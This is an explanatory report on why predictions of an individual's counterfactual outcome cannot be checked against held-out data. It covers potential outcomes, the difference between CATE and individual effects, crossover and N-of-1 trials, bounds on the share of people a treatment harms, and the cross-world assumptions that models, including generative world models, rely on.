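# Validating AI predictions of individual counterfactual outcomes

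## What is an individual counterfactual outcome, and why can it not be observed?

An individual counterfactual outcome is what would have happened to a particular person under an action that the person did not receive. For a patient who took a drug and recovered, it is whether she would have recovered without the drug. Statistical and machine-learning models predict such outcomes for patients who might have had another drug, defendants whom a judge might have released instead of detaining, and borrowers who might have had a different loan. These predictions are hard to check because the predicted outcome never happens. Unlike a weather forecast, which can be compared with the next day's weather, a prediction of how the patient would have fared without the drug has no observed outcome to be compared with.

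### Two outcomes, one of them missing

In the usual notation, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if treated and Y(0) if untreated. For a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery, each is 1 (recovered) or 0 (not recovered). The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). The patient who took the drug and recovered has Y(1) = 1. If her Y(0) is 0, the drug cured her and her effect is +1. If her Y(0) is 1, she would have recovered anyway and her effect is 0. The effect is −1 for someone who would recover without the drug but not with it.

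The widely used textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) illustrates this with two heart-transplant patients, Zeus and Hera. Five days after the operation, Zeus is dead and Hera is alive. To conclude that the transplant killed Zeus or made no difference to Hera, we would have to know what would have happened to each of them without it. No one can observe that, so the example assumes it is known through divine revelation.

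Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The child has one test score at the end of the year and cannot go back and spend the same year on the standard programme. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, describe estimating effects as a missing-data problem. This missing-data problem is unusual because better record-keeping could never have filled the gap.

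Although nobody can observe a treatment's effect on one person, Holland held that causal knowledge is still possible, because researchers can estimate the average effect over a population. The average of Y(1) − Y(0) equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0), and these two averages can come from different people, some who take the treatment and others who do not. But Holland warned that if effects vary a lot from person to person, the average may be irrelevant to the one person of interest, "no matter how carefully we estimate it".

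The usual notation is a simplification because it treats each person's two outcomes as fixed. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out that one person's effect can change over time, depend partly on chance, and look different depending on how researchers measure the outcome. They found that, with these sources of variation, different reasonable definitions of "the effect" can give opposite signs for the effect on the same unit.

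### A trial with two groups

Suppose a trial enrolls two groups of equal size, and a coin toss decides whether each person gets the drug. The trial is so large that sampling error does not matter.

| | Recover if untreated | Recover if treated | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 70% | +0.6 |
| Group B | 90% | 50% | −0.4 |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | +0.1 |

The drug looks mildly useful overall, but it is very useful in group A and does net harm in group B. Suppose the patient who took it and recovered belongs to group A.

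### Four quantities that people confuse

The simplest target is the chance of an outcome under one stated action, such as the 70% chance of recovery for group A under treatment. A model that estimates the chance of recovery if a person like this took the drug makes a prediction under intervention. An ordinary risk model, trained on the trial's records with no regard to who took the drug, would instead give people in group A a 40% chance of recovery. That figure blends the 10% chance without the drug and the 70% chance with it, and is correct for neither action. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, worked on a score for the risk of cardiovascular disease in the absence of statins (drugs that lower cholesterol). *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) covers models that estimate risk under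 preventive treatment, such as blood-pressure drugs, and applies them to the records of 4 million people in the UK.

Giving a model the action as an input is not enough to predict an individual counterfactual outcome. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), which covers systems that simulate how a patient's condition develops after a clinical action, distinguishes such simulation from causal inference. Interpreting a simulation causally also requires a clearly defined intervention and defensible assumptions about why some patients got the treatment and others did not.

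The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average effect among people who share the same recorded characteristics, written E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. In the trial, the CATEs are +0.6 for group A and −0.4 for group B. The CATE depends on which characteristics are recorded. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, gives an example in which each person's effect is x₁² − x₂² + z² + 1, where x₁, x₂ and z are three unrelated characteristics with mean 0 and variance 1. A researcher who records only x₁ gets a CATE of x₁² + 1, which is always positive, while one who records only x₂ gets 3 − x₂², which is negative when x₂ is far enough from zero. For a person with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the two CATEs are +5 and −6, and both are correct because they are averages over different sets of people.

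The individual effect is a third quantity. Recovery is yes or no, so each person's effect is −1, 0 or +1, and nobody in group A has an effect of +0.6. A CATE of +0.6 means only that the people the drug cures outnumber the people it harms by 60 for every 100 people in the group. The trial's figures are equally consistent with the drug harming nobody in group A and with it harming one person in ten.

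This distinction is unclear in the literature's terminology. *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects* (Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2018) defines its target as the CATE, despite its title. *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome* (Bodik, 2026) notes that some authors use the two terms interchangeably.

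The retrospective counterfactual is the last kind, and the one the opening question was about. It uses everything known about the person, including what happened. An example is the chance that a woman in group A who took the drug and recovered would also have recovered without it. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses the example of Ann, who has a headache, to show how this differs from a forecast. In a large randomised trial on people like her, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without. Those two numbers are all she needs to decide whether to take it. Once she has taken the aspirin and the headache has gone, there is no unknown event left to forecast, and the question is whether the aspirin caused her recovery. The trial shows only that the probability it did is between 60% and 100%. Courts face this kind of question whenever a patient sues over a side effect.

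Bodik proves that, in general, two populations can produce the same records and still give different retrospective answers, because they differ in how people's Y(1) and Y(0) are related. To get a single answer, an analyst has to add a cross-world assumption about how one person's potential outcomes are related, which the data cannot in general test. Analysts often add one without noticing. A common shortcut shifts the observed outcome by the CATE, which amounts to assuming that the two outcomes differ by the same amount for all similar people. Another ignores the observed outcome and uses the average for similar people under the other action, as if the two outcomes were unrelated. For the patient in group A, shifting gives 1 − 0.6, a 40% chance that she would have recovered without the drug, while the group average gives 10%. The 40% is impossible. In group A, 10% recover untreated and 70%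 recover treated, so at most a seventh of the treated patients who recovered would have done so without the drug.

### Why a held-out test set fails

Researchers usually validate a predictive model by holding back part of the data and comparing the model's predictions with the outcomes recorded there. Schuler and colleagues explain that this fails for treatment effects because the error to measure is the average squared difference between the predicted and true effects, and no row of any dataset contains the true effect. Panagopoulos (2026) notes in *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* that real datasets have no label against which to check a predicted CATE.

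One model might predict that the patient would have recovered without treatment, and another that she would not. Her row in the test set records only "group A, treated, recovered", so both models fit it perfectly. Adding a million more patients would not supply her untreated outcome, and each new row would also record only one of that patient's possible outcomes.

A prediction of the outcome under one stated action is easier to check, because that outcome is recorded for the people who took the action. In the trial, half of group A took the drug, and 70% of them recovered. That half is a fair sample of the group. In hospital records, the people who took a drug are seldom a fair sample of everyone who might have taken it, so a model's score on them may not reflect how well it predicts for everyone else.

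### Consistency, exchangeability and overlap

So one person's recorded outcome can stand in for another's missing one only under certain assumptions. Almost all work in this field relies on the same three.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome of a person who took the treatment is that person's Y(1), and the recorded outcome of a person who did not is that person's Y(0). It fails when a single code in the records covers several versions of a treatment, which Boyer and colleagues consider particularly likely in electronic health records. It also fails when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, as happens with vaccines, which statisticians call interference. Hernán and Robins give the example of Zeus, who would be so upset by Hera's heart transplant that he would not survive his own. "Zeus's outcome if treated" then has no single value, because it depends on whether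 Hera is treated too.

Exchangeability means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the treated and the untreated would have had the same average outcome if they had all received the same action. Suppose that, outside the trial, doctors give the drug to 90% of group A and only 10% of group B. Now 68% of treated patients recover, compared with 82% of untreated patients. The drug seems harmful, though its average effect is still +0.1, because the untreated are mostly from group B, whose members tend to recover without it. Comparing treated and untreated patients within each group gives the correct recovery rates, 70% against 10% in group A and 50% against 90% in group B. This works only if the records show who belongs to which group. If they don't, there is hidden confounding, which means that unrecorded factors influence both the action and the outcome.

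*Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Pearl, 2012) describes a patient who went through a painful course of serum and wonders how he would have done on a lower dose. The outcomes of randomly chosen patients on the lower dose may not show this, because people who accept the high dose may have needs that make them react differently to a low one.

Overlap, also called positivity, means that people with any given set of characteristics have some chance of receiving either action. If doctors never gave the drug to anyone in group B, there would be no data on its effect in that group.

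The propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. It is 0.5 for everyone in the trial, but when the doctors choose, it is 0.9 in group A and 0.1 in group B. Overlap requires the score to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Rosenbaum and Rubin, who introduced the score, proved that if exchangeability and overlap hold given a set of characteristics, they also hold given the score alone. Researchers can then compare treated and untreated people with equal scores instead of matching them on every characteristic.

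Randomisation secures exchangeability, because a coin toss is unrelated to anything about the patient, recorded or not, and overlap, because the coin can land either way for anyone. It also makes the propensity score known, whereas researchers using ordinary records have to estimate it. Randomisation does not secure consistency. Hernán and Robins say consistency holds by design in an ideal experiment, where the investigators fix exactly what the treatment is, but a real vaccine trial among people who share a house could still violate it. Without randomisation, exchangeability, overlap and consistency are all assumptions, which Hernán and Robins call "often heroic" in their textbook.

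When all three hold, the CATE is identified, meaning that the data and the assumptions allow only one value for it, which is the average outcome of the treated minus the average outcome of the untreated among people with the same characteristics. The individual effect is still not identified, and it can differ greatly from the CATE. Vegetabile shows this in a simulation where each person's effect is 1 + x + z and the analyst records x but not z. Treatment depends only on x, so exchangeability and overlap both hold, and consistency holds by construction. With 2,500 simulated people per run, the CATE estimates were very close to the truth, with an average squared error of 0.02 or less. In one version, x and z partly cancel, and the CATE is close to +1 for nearly everybody, but the true effect is negative for about 36% of people. Who those people are depends mostly on z, which the analyst did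 not record.

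## Can the same person be observed under both actions?

A person can't take a drug and go without it at the same time, but someone with a chronic condition can take it one month and not the next. In a crossover trial, every participant gets both treatments in a random order. In an N-of-1 trial, a single patient switches between treatments over several cycles. These designs come closer than any others to showing both of a person's potential outcomes. But the outcomes are still observed at different times, so researchers need further assumptions to treat them as if they came from the same time.

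### Stable condition, no carry-over, reversible outcome

Suppose a patient takes a placebo in the first period and a drug in the second. In notation like that of *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025), researchers record Y₁(placebo) and Y₂(placebo, drug), where the subscript is the period and the brackets list the treatments so far. The drug's effect in the second period is Y₂(placebo, drug) − Y₂(placebo, placebo). Researchers can't observe the last term because the patient took the drug in that period, so they use Y₁(placebo) instead. This works only if a second period on placebo would have gone like the first, a condition Holland called temporal stability. If the patient takes the drug first, researchers must also assume that it has no effect on the placebo period. This is the assumption of no carry-over, which Holland called causal transience.

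Researchers often leave a gap between treatments, called a wash-out, to limit carry-over. Randomising the order also helps, because a shift that affects everyone, such as a change of season, then cancels out of the average, though not out of one person's result, since their bad month may happen to fall in the placebo period.

Carry-over can affect one outcome and not another. The TriMaster trial (Shields, Dennis and colleagues, 2022, *Patient stratification for determining optimal second and third line therapy*) randomised 525 people with type 2 diabetes to take three drugs in turn, for 16 weeks each. The researchers found no carry-over in HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, but they did find it in body weight. People weighed less if they had taken canagliflozin or sitagliptin in the previous period than if they had taken pioglitazone.

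Many decisions fail these conditions. A surgeon cannot put back a gallbladder to see how the patient would have done with it. A judge can release a defendant after a month in jail, but by then the defendant may have lost a job, and nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if free that month. Death rules out a crossover even when the treatment is reversible, and in practice so does a heart attack, so crossover trials of diabetes and blood-pressure drugs measure blood sugar and blood pressure instead. Psychological therapies are also doubtful candidates, according to *Response heterogeneity*, because their effects may persist after treatment stops. *Personalized Oncology* (2025) describes a similar limit in cancer. N-of-1 trials suit stable chronic conditions, and in the paper's cancer example, the outcome without any treatment had to be simulated.

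### Is response a fixed trait?

Even where a crossover is possible, giving each treatment once doesn't show whether a patient would respond the same way again. In *Individual response to treatment* (2004), the statistician Stephen Senn imagines 1,000 patients with erectile dysfunction that no earlier treatment has helped. Each tries a new drug once, and it works for 700. The drug might always work for 70% of patients and never for the rest, or it might work 70% of the time for every patient. Both possibilities give the same result after one period but very different results after two.

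| Patients, out of 1,000 | Drug always works for 70% of patients | Drug works 70% of the time for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Respond in the first period | 700 | 700 |
| Respond in both periods | 700 | 490 |
| Respond in the first period only | 0 | 210 |
| Respond in the second period only | 0 | 210 |
| Never respond | 300 | 90 |

Of the 700 who responded the first time, all respond again if response is a fixed trait, and 70% do if it is chance. More generally, if each patient has a personal chance of responding, and those chances average 0.7 with variance v, then the share of all patients who respond both times is 0.49 + v. The variance ranges from 0 (pure chance) to 0.21 (a fixed trait), and researchers can estimate it by observing a second period.

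Data from one period cannot show how much of the variation in patients' responses a model could predict. If response is chance, the best possible model gives every patient the same 70% chance of responding, and no genetic test or medical record can improve on it. If response is a fixed trait, a model with the right inputs could identify all 700 responders.

Cut-offs make the problem worse. Senn's second example is a crossover trial of two asthma drugs in which 24 of 32 patients can force out at least 200 ml more air in one second on one drug than on the other. This result doesn't establish that those 24 respond to the drug and the other 8 don't. If the trial were repeated, the same 24 might pass the cut-off again, or, if passing were pure chance, about 18 patients would pass both times, 12 once and 2 never. Suppose the true benefit is 250 ml for every patient and each measurement varies by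 a standard deviation of 100 ml. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of √2 × 100, or about 141 ml, and 36% of patients fall short of 200 ml by chance.

*Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine* (Senn, 2018) describes a trial in which 71 people received both a lower and a higher dose of a drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, and 14 to the higher dose only. The remaining eight responded to the lower dose but not the higher one, which makes little sense pharmacologically. Senn attributes this to people's responses varying from one occasion to the next.

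The mistake is also common in trials where each person gets only one treatment. Paracetamol relieves 59% of headaches within two hours, against 49% for placebo. This doesn't show that paracetamol helps only one person in ten, because Senn (2016), in *Painful dichotomies*, shows that the figures fit equally well with a model in which every patient benefits alike. In that model, the average wait for relief is 2.97 hours on placebo, and the 59% figure implies about 2.24 hours on paracetamol. Senn thinks the model is almost certainly false, but the data cannot rule it out.

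In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration published a chart of the percentage of patients for whom various drugs are ineffective, including 40% for asthma drugs. In *Responder despondency* (2014), Senn traced the chart to a 2001 paper that drew on a drug reference book and did not explain its method.

### Repeating the comparison

In a repeated crossover, each person receives each treatment more than once. Researchers can then split the variation in outcomes into the average effect of the treatment, stable differences between patients, ordinary variation within a patient, and the patient-by-treatment interaction, which is how much the treatment's effect consistently differs from patient to patient. In *Mastering variation* (2016), Senn concluded that there was no sound statistical evidence for the common belief that response to treatment has a strong personal element.

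Blood-pressure drugs now look like an exception. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, a double-blind trial, each patient took four standard drugs one at a time and then repeated two of them. The repeats let the investigators separate consistent personal differences between drugs from temporary or seasonal changes in blood pressure. *Personalised approach to hypertension treatment* (2026), the protocol for a later trial, reports the modelled result: giving each person their best drug would lower blood pressure by 4.4 mm Hg more than giving everyone the same one. This estimate assumes the doctor already knows which drug is best for each patient. It doesn't show that a model could identify that drug from the patient's records before treatment.

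Two well-known series of N-of-1 trials have tested statins, because many people stop taking them after muscle pain or other symptoms and cannot tell whether the drug caused them. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports the SAMSON trial, in which 60 people who had stopped taking statins each received twelve one-month bottles, four containing a statin, four containing a placebo and four empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day on a phone app. The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin, so about 90% of the increase in symptoms on the statin also appeared on placebo.

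*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (2021) reports a similar series, StatinWISE, in which 200 people had six two-month periods of statin or placebo. Among the 151 who could be compared, muscle symptoms on a ten-point scale averaged 0.11 points lower on the statin than on placebo, a difference well within chance.

Both results are averages, so a few participants may still have reacted to the statin. Each participant's own record is precise enough to detect a large reaction but not a mild one. With four months on the statin and four on placebo, the standard error of the difference between one person's statin and placebo averages is about 0.7 (√(1/4 + 1/4)) times the standard deviation of that person's month-to-month variation. Even a precise estimate would give only the person's average effect over several cycles, not the effect in any particular month.

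Small repeated crossovers have the same difficulty at group level. *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate* (2025) tested whether people responded consistently by correlating their first and second responses. The researchers calculated that with 15 participants, the smallest detectable correlation would be 0.44, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.74.

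### What the spread of outcomes can show

Repeated crossovers are rare, long and expensive. Ordinary trials are plentiful, so some researchers have looked for signs of differing effects in the spread of their outcomes. If a drug changed everyone's outcome by the same amount, it would shift the whole distribution without stretching it, and the two arms would have the same variance. In general,

Var(Y(1)) = Var(Y(0)) + Var(effect) + 2Cov(Y(0), effect).

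Researchers usually report the variability ratio, the standard deviation in the treated arm divided by that in the control arm. Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller (2020), in *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, combined 169 randomised trials with 58,687 patients. Antidepressants lowered scores on a standard depression scale by about 2 points more than placebo on average. The variability ratio was very close to 1, which does not support the argument, made by some psychiatrists in defence of the drugs, that this small average hides a group of patients who benefit greatly.

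Equal spread in the two arms does not rule out differences in the drug's effect, because a negative covariance between people's scores without the drug and its effects on them can hide those differences. Suppose depression scores without the drug have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the drug's effects have a standard deviation of 4. The variances are then 64 and 16, and the two arms have equal spread if the covariance is −8, which is a correlation of only −0.25. That would happen if people who would have been more depressed on placebo tended to get larger reductions from the drug, which is quite plausible, since somebody who recovers on placebo has little left to gain. The more the effects vary, the stronger this negative correlation has to be. Volkmann and colleagues found in simulations that large differences in effect would fit their data only if the correlation was strong.

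Conclusions about how much drug response varies can depend on the assumed correlation between drug and placebo effects. *Understanding variability* recounts that McCutcheon and colleagues first assumed a positive correlation and reported that response varied less on antipsychotics than on placebo. When they reanalysed the same 17,202 patients assuming a negative correlation, they found that response varied more on antipsychotics.

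Unequal spread is better evidence than equal spread. If the two arms truly have different standard deviations, the effect cannot be the same for everyone, and the standard deviation of the effects is at least the difference between the arms' standard deviations. But the spread can also differ because some participants drop out or because a scale is noisier at one end, so *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends using unequal spread only as a screening test. Estimates are also often imprecise. In *Inter-Individual Heterogeneity in Aerobic Training Adaptations* (2025), the pooled variance of individual blood-pressure responses to exercise was 35.06, with an interval from −0.65 to 70.76. That estimate corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 mm Hg between people, but the interval is also consistent with no variation.

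Crossover data can help with the missing covariance because they pair two outcomes from one person. Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, used 30 crossover datasets to judge which cross-world assumptions are realistic. The correlation between a person's two outcomes was above 0.5 in 25 of them and averaged 0.74. However, half of the datasets were simulated or heavily edited. The datasets also compare two formulations of a drug, where one would expect a person's outcomes to be similar, so the correlation between outcomes with and without a drug could be much lower. Even at a correlation of 0.74, the difference between the two outcomes varies considerably. If both outcomes have the same standard deviation, that of their difference is about 0.72 times as large, though some of this is ordinary variation between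 occasions.

### Testing a model's predictions on the same people

TriMaster also tested predictions. On average, the three drugs produced almost the same HbA1c, between 59.6 and 60.6 mmol/mol. Shields and colleagues had predicted from earlier data that heavier people would do better on pioglitazone than on sitagliptin, and they did. HbA1c was 1.44 mmol/mol lower on pioglitazone in participants with a body mass index above 30, and 1.48 mmol/mol lower on sitagliptin in those at or below 30.

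In *A five-drug class model using routinely available clinical features to optimise prescribing*, Dennis, Young and colleagues (2025) tested predictions for each participant. They had trained a model on 100,107 occasions when patients in England started one of five types of diabetes drug. From nine routine characteristics, such as age, sex, weight and kidney function, the model predicts a patient's HbA1c on each type. In the English records, they could check it only by matching each patient with a similar patient who took a different type. In TriMaster, they could compare the same participant's HbA1c on two drugs. Over 1,063 such comparisons, the drug with the lower predicted HbA1c had an average predicted advantage of 2.3 mmol/mol and an average observed advantage of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.4).

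This is unusually direct evidence, but it does not test each individual prediction. The model had predicted HbA1c values that were too low for TriMaster overall, so Dennis and colleagues first adjusted its average prediction for each drug to fit the trial. The comparison therefore tested the model's predictions of how the difference between drugs varies with patient characteristics, but not its prediction of the average difference. Each participant also took each drug only once, so Senn's problem still applies. A person who did 5 points better on sitagliptin may have a lasting advantage on it or may have done better by chance during those four months. The agreement between 2.3 and 1.9 is between averages, in which such chance variation largely cancels out.

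Patients who can safely try several treatments may not need a prediction. In the TriMaster trial, participants tried three drugs. *Patient preference for second and third line therapies in type 2 diabetes* calculates that 70% would be on the drug that gave them the lowest HbA1c if each received the one they preferred, compared with 30% if everyone received canagliflozin. Some of that 70% is due to participants learning their HbA1c results, but 53% already preferred their best drug before they were told.

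*Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) proposes that a large AI model suggest a treatment for a particular patient and that, when the uncertainty is high, the patient test the suggestion in an N-of-1 trial. The trial would provide evidence about the patient's own response, provided that the condition is stable and the treatment wears off.

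## How much can data on many people reveal about one person?

Repeated crossovers are rare, so most datasets hold one outcome per person. A large randomised trial still shows accurately how people fare with and without a treatment. But the two arms contain different people, so the trial does not show how outcomes in one arm pair with outcomes in the other. That pairing is needed to calculate the effect on one person, though not the average effect.

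### Two models that fit the same trial

Suppose a health score runs from 0 to 1, and in a trial both the treated and untreated people's scores are spread evenly over that range. Let U be a person's untreated score, so Y(0) = U. The treatment may do nothing, so that the person's treated score is Y(1) = U. Or it may reverse the order of the scores, so that Y(1) = 1 − U and someone who would score 0.9 without treatment scores 0.1 with it. The reversal would leave half the people worse off. Both models produce the same distribution of scores in each arm, so even an infinitely large trial could not distinguish them.

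*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses this pair of models to find how accurately anyone could guess one person's missing outcome. An untreated person who scored y would have scored y with treatment in the no-effect model and 1 − y in the reversal model. Both models produce the same data, so an analyst must make the same guess under both. Since 1/2 is the midpoint of y and 1 − y, any other guess is further from one of them. The safest guess is therefore 1/2 for everyone. Its squared error is (y − 1/2)², which averages 1/12 over all values of y. No method has a smaller worst-case error, however much trial data it uses.

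That 1/12 is also the variance of the treated scores, so it is the average squared error of an analyst who ignores each person's own outcome and predicts the average treated score for everyone. Unless the analyst assumes something about how treated and untreated scores are paired, knowing how a person did without the treatment does not reduce the worst-case error. An analyst who assumes the no-effect model and predicts y makes no error if that model is true. If the reversal model is true, the average squared error is 1/3, four times as large as with the cautious guess.

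A more powerful AI model has the same problem. Some generative models answer counterfactual questions by inferring the hidden noise that produced the observed outcome, then rerunning the model with the same noise and a different action. In the example, the model would infer U from the untreated score and use it to generate the treated score. But a second model could use 1 − U in place of U in the treated arm. It would generate the same data with the same likelihood and give the opposite counterfactual. *Counterfactual World Models* proves more generally that relabeling the noise separately for each action, while keeping its overall distribution the same, changes no prediction that could be checked against data. Better likelihood or calibration on held-out data is therefore no evidence that such a model's counterfactuals are right.

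### How many people does a treatment harm?

Trial data rule out some pairings of outcomes with and without treatment, and it is easy to see how many when the outcome is yes-or-no. A treatment harms someone if they would recover without it but not with it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the smallest and largest shares of people harmed that are consistent with the data.

Among people with the same characteristics, let m0 be the recovery rate without treatment and m1 the rate with it. Everyone the treatment harms belongs to both the share m0 who would recover untreated and the share 1 − m1 who would not recover treated, so the share harmed cannot exceed the smaller of the two. The difference m0 − m1 equals the share harmed minus the share helped, so the share harmed is at least m0 − m1, and it cannot be negative. Averaged over the population, the share harmed therefore lies between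 E[max(0, m0 − m1)] and E[min(m0, 1 − m1)]. Kallus proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data.

In the two-group trial from the start of this report, the bounds are as follows.

| | Recover if untreated (m0) | Recover if treated (m1) | Smallest share harmed | Largest share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Group B | 90% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
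| Everyone, with groups recorded | 50% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone, with groups not recorded | 50% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The trial's overall results are consistent with a drug that harms nobody, but the results broken down by group imply that the drug harms at least a fifth of all patients, even though its average effect is positive.

The sensible policy here is to treat group A and leave group B untreated. Kallus also bounds the share of people for whom such a policy makes the wrong choice, those who would have recovered only under the other action. In this trial the share is between 0 and 10%. For the policy with the best average outcomes, the lower bound is always 0, so no dataset can prove that it makes the wrong choice for anyone, but the upper bound is usually above 0.

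Bounds from real data can be very wide. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lung-cancer trial in which 67.2% of patients who received pembrolizumab with chemotherapy had a severe adverse event, against 65.8% in the placebo group. Although these rates are nearly identical, by the argument above the share of patients who would have a severe event with pembrolizumab but not without it could be anywhere from 1.4% to 34.2%.

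Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, show that the gap between the bounds depends on how well patients' characteristics predict whichever of the two outcomes is easier to predict, so better data on those characteristics narrow the bounds only by improving that prediction. In group A, the untreated outcome is easier to predict, since 90% of untreated patients fail to recover, and the remaining 10% equals the width of the group's bounds. Group B's untreated outcome is equally predictable, so its bounds have the same width. The bounds meet only if the characteristics predict one of the two outcomes with certainty, which agrees with Kallus's theorem on when the data determine the share harmed.

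Liang and Wu also prove that dividing people more finely never widens the true bounds, and that four well-chosen groups are enough to give the narrowest bounds. A model sorts people by which of four events is most probable for them: recovering with treatment, not recovering with it, recovering without it, or not recovering without it. The analyst then counts the trial's recoveries in each group. If the model sorts people badly, the bounds become wider but stay valid, because their validity depends on randomisation rather than the model.

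Small groups can make the estimated bounds too narrow. If a drug doesn't change a group's recovery rate, the treated patients will still do worse by chance in about half of all trials, and the formula counts each such difference as harm. Liang and Wu show that, on average, the estimated bounds are no wider than the true ones. A narrow estimated range from many small groups may therefore be due to chance, so it needs its own confidence interval.

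All this assumes that the data come from a trial or that the records include the factors that determined who got treated. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen, 2023) covers records with hidden confounding. With such records, the analyst can rule out harm only for patients who took the drug and recovered and for patients who went without it and did not recover. In the earlier example where doctors gave the drug mostly to group A, these patients make up 43% of the total, so if the records omit group membership, the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 57%.

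For an outcome on a scale, the equivalent limits are called Makarov bounds. If 60% of treated people score below a threshold and 40% of untreated people do, the treatment must have moved at least 20% of people from above the threshold to below it. The lower bound on the share of people whose score the treatment lowers is the largest such gap over all thresholds, and the upper bound follows from the largest gap in the other direction. Yan and colleagues show that computing the gaps separately for people with different characteristics and then averaging gives narrower bounds than pooling everyone.

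Suppose the scores in both arms of a trial follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the treated average is 0.5 higher, which most medical researchers would call a decent effect. The treatment could then have lowered the scores of anywhere from 0 to 80% of people. The share could reach 80% only if most people lost a little and a minority gained a lot. That would be an odd pattern, but the trial data cannot rule it out.

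### Assumptions that give a single answer

To get one number instead of a range, the analyst has to assume how people's two outcomes are related. The patient who took the drug and recovered was in group A, and the table shows three ways of pairing the outcomes in that group. All three produce 10% recovery without the drug and 70% with it.

| Assumption about group A | Drug cures | Drug harms | Recover either way | Recover neither way | Chance that she would have recovered anyway |
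|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug harms nobody | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| The two outcomes are independent | 63% | 3% | 7% | 27% | 10% |
| The drug harms as many as the data allow | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The last column is the share who recover either way divided by the 70% who recover with the drug.

A trial can refute the assumption that a drug harms nobody, but it cannot confirm it. In group B, fewer people recover with the drug than without it, so the assumption is false there. The results in group A are consistent with the assumption.

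A different weakness of assuming independence is that the assumption's meaning depends on what the records contain. Without group membership, an analyst would assume independence across the whole population and estimate the share harmed as 50% × 40%, or 20%. With it, the analyst would assume independence within each group and estimate 3% in group A and 45% in group B, or 24% overall. Learning which group people belong to would therefore change the assumption as well as the estimate. Liang and Wu note that some earlier work assumed independence to get a single figure, and that later work assumed only that the two outcomes are positively correlated among similar people. In the two-group trial, positive correlation within each group would narrow the range from 20–30% to 20–24%.

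Two assumptions are common for outcomes measured on a scale. Additive noise is the assumption behind shifting a person's observed outcome by the CATE. Preserved ranks means that each person keeps the same position in the ordering, so someone at the 84th percentile without treatment would also be at the 84th percentile with it. Suppose untreated scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, while treated scores follow one with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. An untreated patient who scored 60 would have scored 70 with treatment under additive noise and 80 under preserved ranks. If her two outcomes are independent, the best prediction is 60, the treated average.

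The trial is evidence against additive noise here, because the two arms have different spreads. No such test can count against preserved ranks, because any two distributions can be matched rank by rank. In the example with U, both assumptions happen to give Y(1) = U, and nothing in the arms, including their equal spread, shows whether that is right.

Knowledge of the mechanism can justify an assumption that outcome data cannot. *Counterfactual World Models* deals with physical systems, such as a boat that a hidden current pushes off course. A world model predicts what happens next after an action. Before the boat moves, the model can at best average over all possible currents. Afterwards, the boat's actual position shows how far this current pushed it, and the paper adds that push to the model's prediction for a different heading. Physics justifies the additive assumption here because, over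 a short time, two separate forces contribute almost independently to the boat's position, and the error shrinks with the square of the time step.

Researchers tested the correction in four simulators, where they could replay the same event with a different action. The predictions explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactuals without the correction and 86–96% with it. The correction can fail when objects collide, or when the hidden factor multiplies the action instead of adding to it, as when a worn motor delivers only part of each command. A patient's metabolism may well multiply a drug's effect in the same way.

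A causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, narrows down individual outcomes less than a known mechanism does. The no-effect and reversal models have the same graph, so the graph alone cannot distinguish them. But a graph can help if it excludes certain arrows. Suppose the trial also recorded who was frail at the start, and all untreated frail people scored below 0.5 while all other untreated people scored above it. If treated frail people also score below 0.5, the reversal model is wrong, since it predicts that they score above 0.5. This argument works only if frailty affects the score solely through U, so that the same rule links the treated and untreated scores for frail and robust people alike.

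In *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026) turn this idea into a general test. A counterfactual map is a rule that converts a person's outcome under one treatment into that person's outcome under another. If baseline characteristics influence the outcome only through the hidden cause, the true map must convert each baseline group's outcome distribution under one treatment into that group's distribution under the other. The maps that fit the data are then the true map combined with any smooth rearrangement of outcomes that leaves every group's distribution unchanged. The more the groups differ, the fewer such rearrangements exist. In a simulation with two outcome measures, data from one baseline group left every counterfactual outcome possible, two groups left two candidates for each person, and four groups left one.

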